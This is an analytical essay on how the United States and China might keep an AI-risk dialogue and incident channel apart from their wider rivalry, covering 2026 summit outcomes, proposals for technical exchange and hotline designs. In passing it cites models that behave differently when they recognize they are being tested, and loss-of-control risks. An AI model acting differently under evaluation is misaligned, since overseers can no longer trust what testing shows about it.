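# Separating AI risk from U.S.-China rivalry: the agenda and staffing of a bilateral working group

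## What it means to separate AI risk from the wider rivalry

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and they compete over it as well as over trade, military power and influence abroad. But some of the dangers of AI threaten both countries. A criminal group could use a powerful AI model to attack banks or hospitals in either one, and officials in one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system in the other for a deliberate attack. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a line for warning each other of serious accidents. How useful these arrangements are will depend partly on whether officials can keep them separate from other disputes, such as those over advanced chips, tariffs, rare-earth minerals and Taiwan.

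The U.S. and Chinese presidents have both spoken in favour of talking about AI while competing. At the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the two AI powers compete but can do more by cooperating. He proposed that they keep exchanging views on the technology's risks and benefits, guard together against its misuse and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI affects the future of humanity and that the two countries should stay in dialogue. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported both remarks in *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). Xi also brought up the wider dispute when he said that each country should play to its strengths instead of putting up defences against the other, which was probably a complaint about American limits on chip sales.

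### Compartmentalization and linkage

Compartmentalization means handling one issue separately, so that disputes over other issues do not stop work on it and neither side trades it for concessions on them. The International Space Station is an example. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States imposed heavy sanctions on Russia, but American and Russian crews kept flying to the station in each other's spacecraft.

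Linkage, the opposite practice, makes progress on one issue depend on conduct or concessions on another. The U.S. Congress did this in 1974 with the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which denied the Soviet Union normal trade terms for as long as Moscow restricted emigration. Compartmentalization gives up the leverage that linkage provides in return for continuity, so it appeals most to a government that thinks the separated issue matters more than whatever it could gain by threatening to end talks.

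Separating AI risk from the wider rivalry can mean two things, and people often conflate them. It can mean protecting a channel from suspension, so that officials still meet or answer the phone in the week after an arms sale to Taiwan or a new round of tariffs. It can also mean keeping other demands off the agenda, so that a meeting on testing AI models does not turn into one on chip sales or stolen trade secrets.

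A channel can have one of these protections without the other. Officials might meet every quarter, even through the worst crises, and spend each session trading complaints about chips. They might also hold a technical exchange limited to testing methods, and one government might cancel it because of an incident at sea. The remedies also differ, because agreed terms of reference can keep an agenda narrow but do little to stop a leader from cancelling a meeting to show anger. The two aims may even be in some tension, since a government loses little by suspending talks that involve nothing else it wants.

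The days before the leaders' November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen were a small test of whether talks can be protected from suspension. On 16 November the U.S. Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. The same day, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a new agreement between the United States and nine other countries on AI supply chains would affect the meeting. Zeng (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that the spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI and then said the two sides remained in contact about the summit. Beijing had complained without making the meeting conditional, and the leaders met on 19 November. This is weak evidence about an AI channel, though, because cancelling a summit with tariffs at stake has far more serious consequences than cancelling a meeting of technical experts.

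Keeping other demands off the agenda has gone less well. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that intellectual property protection would share the top of the September summit's agenda with the risks of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Chinese scholars worry particularly about additions from the American side. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants to limit cooperation to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous systems. The newsletter aisafetychina reports, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, that Cai also warned against using AI security as a general excuse to treat civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as security threats.

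### Export controls, tracks and formats

Export controls, which are government limits on selling or transferring technology abroad, are the dispute most likely to intrude on AI talks. In AI, they apply mainly to advanced chips and, since 2026, to some models. As of November 2026, the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could obtain under American licence was the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia. The Commerce Department's November measures also reached chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese firms can rent computing power they cannot buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. In 2025 China put its own export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and semiconductors, in response to American tariffs. Officials have more trouble keeping chip controls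 out of an AI dialogue than tariffs on other goods, because chip controls apply to the technology the dialogue exists to discuss.

Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1, talks that include both officials and private experts Track 1.5, and talks among private experts only Track 2. The longest-running Track 2 series on AI between the United States and China joins Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, count 14 rounds since October 2019, along with an interim report and three studies of AI terminology from each side. During that time, the two governments went more than two years without formal AI talks. Private experts can clarify what the other side means by a term, but they cannot commit a government to anything.

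Within Track 1, a dialogue, a working group and an incident channel serve different purposes. The dialogue of 2026 is a series of intergovernmental meetings for exchanging views, and it can go on for years without producing a document. A working group is a standing body of officials and experts, below the level of ministers, that meets regularly on a defined subject. For example, the Board of Trade, a new U.S.-China body for managing trade in non-sensitive goods, launched a working group in September on barriers to agricultural sales, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

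An incident channel is an agreed line and procedure for one government to alert the other to a serious AI incident. An AI incident is a discrete malfunction, compromise or misuse of an AI system that endangers life or property and needs an urgent response. Such a channel might go unused for years and still be worth having. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have compared the channel agreed in September to the Cold War "red telephone".

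A government can suspend a dialogue or a working group by publicly calling off its meetings. An incident channel has no meetings to call off, and it fails when one side doesn't send a warning or the other doesn't answer it. So far the two governments have announced a dialogue and promised an incident channel, but an AI working group remains a proposal.

### From the first agreement to the Washington summit

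At a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) describes discussions of AI risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern, and treats the meeting as the point when AI became a standing item on the two governments' agenda. That seems to overstate what the meeting achieved, since the delegations were poorly matched and no second meeting followed. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing that statement. This is plausible, though six months and a good deal of separate nuclear diplomacy came between the talks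 and the statement.

The last official talks took place in May 2024, and none followed in the next two years, according to Xiao (2026), *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, an essay that Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua center, wrote for *Foreign Policy* and the center republished. Neither government announced a suspension. The talks seem to have lapsed during a change of American president, and neither sort of separation described above would have prevented that. A channel can end without a dispute if no one on either side is responsible for calling the next meeting.

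Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 revived the idea. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no agenda, but U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. That month, scholars at a leading Chinese foreign policy institute cited Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, as a sign of how fast the risks were growing. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, a timetable Beijing never confirmed, but they took about eighteen. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would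 meet before Xi's visit to Washington, for the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency.

The meeting took place within the trade negotiations. On 20 September, Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met at JPMorgan Chase's Manhattan headquarters, joined by U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. They hoped to prepare agreements on trade, AI and critical minerals together, and the first item was a tariff truce due to expire on 10 November, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under" their economic and trade consultation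 mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Holding the AI dialogue under the trade consultations could make it harder to separate from the wider rivalry. A shared venue doesn't by itself link the issues, and there is no public evidence that either side offered something on AI in exchange for something on tariffs. But the people who discussed AI in New York were also bargaining over tariffs and minerals, which makes such an exchange easier. At the Washington summit, the leaders extended the tariff truce by only two months (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). If the truce fails and the trade consultations break down, the AI talks could be suspended too. On the other hand, Bessent and He have their leaders' confidence and meet often, and AI talks might have been delayed even longer without a trade round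 to attach them to.

Beijing has not made clear who runs the new dialogue on the Chinese side. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's Mao Ning advised the reporter to ask the responsible Chinese department but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Her answer suggests, but does not prove, that the foreign ministry does not run the dialogue.

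### Two texts for one agreement

The summit of 23–25 September produced no joint document on AI, and each government published its own list of results. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. The Korea Times report quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. Xinhua published China's list the next day as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh on that list, between counter-narcotics and the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

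| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

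The two texts match closely enough that officials must have negotiated the sentences together. The difference in name probably matters little for now, because Trump wants all U.S. documents to use "SI" for the technology as a whole. He dislikes the word "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound fake. But the name could cause trouble later. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and an official who took "SI incident" in that sense might decide that an accident with an ordinary model did not call for a warning. Neither government has defined an incident under either name.

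The texts also differ on timing. "In November" commits the governments to that month, while "by November" would have allowed an earlier meeting. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that the two sides counted the New York talks as the first.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was ready to continue exchanges through the AI dialogue, and in the same statement called for a global system of AI governance with the United Nations at its centre. Guo also described the bilateral talks as part of building a stable relationship between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The two positions leave room for a bilateral exchange on risk, but China's suggests that AI may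 be hard to separate from the wider relationship. A government that treats the dialogue as part of that relationship has less reason to protect it when the relationship sours.

The Chinese list also included a decision by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum is separate from the AI incident channel, and neither government has explained how the two would work together if an AI system caused a military emergency.

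### November 2026

Treasury Secretary Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said its purpose was to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

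This agenda, which came from the American account, was wider than the one Bessent had described in May, when the stated aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that China's public summary had mentioned risks and benefits but listed no areas of work. By then, the governments had not publicly set a separate date for the exchange or said who would staff the incident channel and what the side receiving an alert should do next.

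No public record of a separate November session has come to light, whether an announced date, a list of participants or a document. Officials may have met privately, the meeting may have been postponed, or the governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange they had promised. The South Korean news agency Yonhap had read the September wording as referring to the leaders' conversation, while the Associated Press had described an AI-specific dialogue scheduled for November. If the leaders' conversation was the exchange, the two governments kept their commitment without any of the technical discussion that Bessent had outlined nine days earlier.

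Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. In one version he gave, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. Only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a target, but either would go well beyond the Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

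The written record does not settle which version the leaders had in mind. No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

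Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the contest for AI supremacy would not affect it. In the same interview he defended the new chip restrictions and argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. A government can hold all of these positions at once, and separating AI risk from the rivalry requires it to. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are also likely to decide the future of the tariff truce.

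## The case for a narrow technical exchange

Several American researchers think the AI talks would be easier to protect from the rivalry if neither government used them to negotiate. Officials and technical experts would meet regularly to describe how they test AI models and handle the dangers they find, but would make no commitments. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a July commentary for Brookings, sets out this view most fully. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, and Carl Schonander, a former State Department diplomat, want specialists in the two governments to exchange information, plans and research on a short list of technical risks. Much of the exchange would concern what developers do before they release a model, such as red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

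The idea predates the current talks. In April 2024, shortly before officials met in Geneva, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a working group to share standards and procedures for testing AI. CNAS's *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) treats regular, reliable contact as the hardest thing to achieve. CNAS expected both sides to arrive with grievances, China's about export controls and America's about the use of AI in human rights abuses. A working group could not settle these disputes, so its members should get through them quickly and move on, which seems more realistic than banning complaints. CNAS did want some agreements, and the full text in The Diplomat suggests a procedure for when a drone stops communicating in waters where both navies are operating. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing two years later, think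 the talks should not aim even for shared norms.

### Acting in parallel

The case for a narrow technical exchange starts from self-interest. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expects each country to make its own systems safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. He calls this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country also has reasons to want the other's systems to be safe. MacCarthy and Schonander's earlier commentary, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), cites the argument that a cyberattack that closed much of China's manufacturing would have worldwide effects like those of the COVID pandemic.

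Under the parallel approach, neither side tests its models, adopts safeguards or slows development only because the other has agreed to do the same. Each takes safety measures it would take anyway, so neither asks for a concession in return. The argument for this approach is that it protects the work from disputes over other matters, because a government that stopped testing its own models to punish its rival would mainly endanger itself.

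This protection covers the safety work better than the meetings. American officials would presumably attend to learn something, and Beijing could still withhold that information. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former U.S. officials argue that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The more valuable the insight, the more Beijing could hope to gain by threatening to cancel. Sheehan argues that Washington should be willing to walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain. A dispute could still end the talks, but each country would continue its own safety work.

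The last step in the argument is that repeated contact makes harder subjects possible. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides might eventually discuss red lines and limits on releasing models, once gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. Sheehan considers trust both unrealistic and unnecessary. He hopes to build confidence that the other side understands the technology and its risks. Americans need not believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger seriously, but a detailed conversation will often show whether those officials have thought about it and worked on safeguards. Sheehan's claim is smaller and more convincing, since it could hold even if relations never improve.

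There is some historical evidence that early contact between experts helps. To make an accidental or rogue launch less likely, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), earlier contact between experts helped that effort succeed, while the lack of such contact hindered similar sharing with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favour it. The Soviet case fits the parallel approach because Washington helped a rival for the sake of its own safety. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of expert contact from the other differences among these countries.

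MacCarthy and Schonander's own Cold War precedent is less suitable. In their May commentary, they pointed to American and Soviet work on satellite monitoring, inspections and missile data. That work was meant to verify arms control agreements, and they want the AI talks to avoid such agreements.

### What stays off the agenda

All of these authors reject "chips for safety", a deal in which the United States would ease export controls on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, wants Washington to refuse such a deal now as it did in 2024. He also considers a grand bargain to calm the whole AI competition unrealistic and undesirable.

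Governments should not trade AI safety measures for concessions, mainly because, as Sheehan argues, AI safety is a changing problem that takes sustained effort, and a government that works on it only as a concession will do so half-heartedly. Trading safety measures would also give a government a reason to delay a precaution until it got something in return.

The other reasons are political. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, from January 2024, called settling export controls in the talks a nonstarter, given the Biden administration's position. MacCarthy and Schonander add that keeping the two issues separate lets people who want tighter controls still support the talks. They cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants both. Many Chinese experts object that chips cannot be left out of talks about AI.

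Washington has involved the same department in its chip restrictions and its AI dialogue with China. The chip rule of 16 November requires companies in five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, to obtain American licences for advanced chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). China promised "necessary measures" in response, according to Stan's *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent is also the main American spokesman for the AI dialogue. Technical experts could leave chips off their agenda, but their Chinese counterparts would know that the department speaking for the dialogue had also helped draft the restrictions.

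The second exclusion is policy on open models. Anyone can download and modify an open model, often removing its safeguards, and most Chinese models are open. MacCarthy and Schonander would let experts discuss how to make such models more secure, an unsolved technical problem, but oppose using the talks to press China to restrict them. Beijing would see that pressure as a way to hold back its AI industry, and the United States does not restrict its own open models. The Trump administration even encouraged them in its 2025 AI Action Plan.

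MacCarthy and Schonander also exclude Chinese access to American models from the talks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and it gave selected organizations access to strengthen their defences. By July the project had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander concede that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but leave it out because it is politically impossible in Washington. This is a weaker reason than the one they give for excluding chips, because helping a bank or hospital fix its software is the kind of risk reduction the talks are for.

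The ban on bargaining applies to both Washington and Beijing. China may not offer safety measures to get chips, and the United States may not use safety talks as another form of export control by limiting what Chinese models can do. Suspicion on this point is probably a bigger obstacle than indifference to the risks. A column in Jewish World Review argues that the challenge is to persuade Chinese officials that AI safety is not a pretext for holding China back. American officials have sometimes made that harder. In May, Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead and said the lead was why Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

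MacCarthy has not entirely followed this rule himself. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), published the same day as the Brookings commentary, proposes that auditors test all AI models against common safety standards. Companies that host foreign open models would have to make sure the models had passed American safety certification. MacCarthy describes information sharing in the bilateral dialogue as a possible first step towards such a system. The standards would also apply to American models, and he presents the plan as an alternative to banning Chinese ones. Even so, a Chinese official who read both commentaries could reasonably wonder whether the exchange of testing methods was preparation for a new barrier to Chinese models.

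### Sharing safety methods without sharing capabilities

Some Americans raise a different objection, that a technical exchange would help China compete. RAND points out that many safety methods also make AI more capable or can be used for other purposes. A test of whether a model can assist in a cyberattack could help someone train a model to carry one out. Research into the inner workings of models, meant to show whether they are safe, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. A military might also rely on AI in more dangerous settings if the systems were safer.

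Sheehan would judge each method by how much it improves safety relative to capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but experts can rarely estimate either number in advance. Singer proposes firmer limits, under which the two sides could discuss how to organize a red team but should not reveal specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data from a model.

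RAND's safer option is to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might learn something about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations as of January 2025 required some form of it. Sheehan would also move to broader discussion if direct technical exchange proved too risky. But he would lose part of what he wants from the talks, because each side would learn less about whether the other can detect a dangerous model.

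A leak may do less harm now than when RAND wrote, because American experts have fewer secrets to protect from a rival that is nearly level. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Benchmarks do not capture everything, though, and RAND argued that even a lead of months could matter if progress became much faster.

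### Whether exchange changes behaviour

Chinese researchers have recently done more safety work without any U.S.-China bargain. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found the results similar to his company's. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a count by the research group Concordia AI cited in the Jewish World Review column.

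This supports the claim that each side will act for its own reasons. It also raises doubts about how much official talks would add, because the two governments held none in that period. Published research may have been enough. *MAD problem* quotes Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, as saying that if both countries "read the same technical papers", they may both respond reasonably.

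Sheehan thinks official talks would help each government learn more about what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, leaders in each country will assume that the other is ignoring safety in order to win, and will feel pressure to race. Better information could weaken that pressure, but only if it is reassuring. American officials might instead conclude that Chinese developers were skipping important tests, and Chinese officials might conclude the same about American developers.

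MacCarthy and Schonander's best example of an understanding without a bargain is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. They argue that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already wanted humans to control nuclear launches. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, describes a harder process in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Beijing is sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so agreeing meant breaking with Moscow. The accounts are compatible, because a government can find it politically difficult to announce a policy it already holds. But they suggest that an exchange will involve negotiation once the two sides want to make a joint statement. There is also little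 sign that the 2024 statement changed what either military did.

An exchange is most likely to change developers' behaviour when it offers a method they want but lack. At a Brookings event in October, Sheehan gave the example of models that behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested, according to China Daily. A laboratory with no good way to detect this would probably adopt a method that worked.

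Precautions that slow AI development are harder to secure. A government that delays a powerful model may lose ground to a rival that does not, so it might delay only if the rival did too, and the parallel approach cannot arrange that. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sheehan accepts that his approach might prove insufficient and says the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. He treats binding agreements as a bonus but does not say what would show that they had become necessary.

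### Keeping leaders interested

The Geneva meeting of 2024 was close to what these authors want, a discussion of risks with no agreement to sign. Sullivan says it identified areas that needed more work but produced no significant results. The authors blame its failure largely on the mismatched delegations, but the mismatch does not explain why neither government arranged a better meeting.

Four months before the Geneva talks, Brookings warned that the dialogue would need early successes to show both sides it was worth the effort. CNAS, in The Diplomat, feared that it would suffer from the same lack of commitment that had weakened contacts between the two militaries. This could be a difficulty for a technical exchange, because experts can produce useful work for years without giving a president anything to announce. MacCarthy and Schonander partly answer it by suggesting that an exchange could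 lead to shared statements, like the nuclear one, for leaders to make when they meet.

Leaders seem to want such statements. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the two sides discussed making AI cooperation one of its "deliverables", according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). The leaders left with their unwritten understanding on military AI, but there is no public sign of the technical exchange. Leaders' interest in AI does not seem to guarantee that experts will meet.

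It may still be necessary. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said at the October event that even a limited official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top" to engage. He hoped the November session would set up regular talks and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents, and thought both feasible. He would start with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, and add to it over time.

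Beijing may want more than a technical exchange. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two countries should go beyond guarding against risks and jointly discuss global rules and standards, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander would leave that subject to a separate forum. If Washington refused to open one, Beijing might see little reason to send its best experts to a group that only compared testing methods.

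## The case for starting with an incident channel

An emergency line might interest both governments more than an exchange of testing methods, since each would want to know at once if an AI system in the other country was attacking its banks or power grid. Some researchers therefore think the two sides should start with crisis communication. Their main argument is that experts can compare testing methods at any time, but officials need a line, a shared vocabulary and a named counterpart before an incident begins, because they will not have time to arrange them afterwards.

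Such a line also requires little trust. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, said in September that the two sides would only have to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). He thought an alert system could become the first U.S.-China mechanism specifically for AI crises.

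In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misreading without limiting what either side may build. It includes no verification or enforcement and would not change the balance of AI power, so there is little to bargain over. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that American officials kept chip export controls out of the proposal they made in New York on 20 September. Both governments accepted the channel in principle within a week, which required little of them. Setting it up will take much more work.

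### Cold War models and existing lines

Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, made an early version of this case in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), a few weeks after the Geneva talks. He took two U.S.-Soviet agreements as his models. The 1963 hotline agreement followed the Cuban missile crisis, during which the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a telegraph company's messenger to collect its cables. The 1971 agreement on accident measures covered what the two governments would tell each other, including news of nuclear weapons accidents and warnings of planned missile launches.

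Ruhl wanted an AI equivalent of both agreements. He suggested the two countries might also notify each other of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Those promises would be much harder to obtain than accident warnings. A training run is usually a commercial secret, and the precedent Ruhl cited was a rule that required American developers to notify their own government. That rule lapsed when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025.

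Ruhl would have accepted either a new line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. The two publicly known lines are the Beijing-Washington hotline, from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries, from 2008. Elmgren and Koh think neither is good enough, as they explain in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The military link requires 48 hours' notice of a call. The officials who answer lack the expertise to describe an AI failure or judge how serious it is. The two governments have no shared definitions or procedures for such an event. Beijing has also left calls unanswered when relations were bad.

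A new channel could close the gaps in expertise and protocols by putting technical staff at each end and giving them an agreed form to fill in. Speed and resilience depend more on politics. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who has written that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

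Leaders might shorten that wait by deciding in advance which technical facts a duty officer may send or acknowledge without asking first, whereas a faster connection would not shorten it. Elmgren and Koh want something close to this advance permission, with notices going to technical staff before they go to political leaders.

### The IAPS design

The institute's fuller proposal came out in September, the month in which officials were due to meet. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body with four functions:

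- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's domestic rules;
- setting procedures for notifying each other of an incident;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

The incident channel is much more than a telephone line. Its routine sharing overlaps with the technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander want, but its purpose would be to prepare for emergencies. That would make progress easier to judge, by checking whether the two sides had agreed on a notification form and tested it.

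Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group, led by representatives each government appoints, and several subgroups, all introduced in phases. The subgroups would include technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry, and would cover both military and non-military matters. Godek and Elmgren take the format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. The MMCA has also been interrupted. They conclude from such precedents that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both see some practical or strategic value in attending.

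Several design principles in the earlier preview would help keep the channel separate from the wider rivalry. Only the United States and China would take part, because more countries would bring more political agendas. Participation would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments. Officials would exchange technical facts about dangers both countries face, such as malfunctions, loss of control, and theft or misuse by third parties. They would handle accusations, intelligence and arguments over AI governance elsewhere. Civilian agencies would run the channel, since Elmgren and Koh think political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military contacts.

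The channel is for civilian agencies, but its format comes from a military agreement and the September proposal includes military subgroups, which is a little awkward. Godek and Elmgren would use existing defence communication lines for military AI in the physical world, presumably including drones and ships. Military AI in cyberspace would apparently fall to the new dialogue, so if Beijing cut off military contacts after an arms sale to Taiwan, the civilian subgroups might have trouble continuing on their own.

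Elmgren and Koh expect Americans to worry that China will demand concessions for joining, as it has with earlier mechanisms. They think the best safeguard is for both governments to feel about equally threatened, so that neither can extract concessions from the other. They see some signs of this. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos seems to have led the Trump administration to strengthen its oversight of frontier models. Xi has warned of "technological loss of control", and China's 2025 emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Equal concern would help start a channel but may not last. A government that came to depend less on the other's warnings could threaten to stop sending its own.

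In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. This is not wholly independent support for IAPS, because Steven Kelly and Karson Elmgren had travelled to China together that spring to make the American case on loss of control. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe the trip in *Ahead of Beijing*. Nurmamat's *US-China talks need to be 'institutionalised' to ease tensions in AI era* reports that Richard Haass, a former director of policy planning at the State Department, wants meetings between senior officials to become so routine that they are no longer "news". Haass was talking about the whole relationship, and regular meetings of senior officials would not by themselves get a technician in Beijing an answer at night.

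Regular use also has a drawback, because a government can cancel meetings to show displeasure. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. The two governments could limit the damage by agreeing that duty officers would keep answering the line and exchanging test messages while other meetings were suspended.

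### Deciding what counts as an incident

Elmgren and Koh count an event as an AI incident only if it endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. They leave out slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

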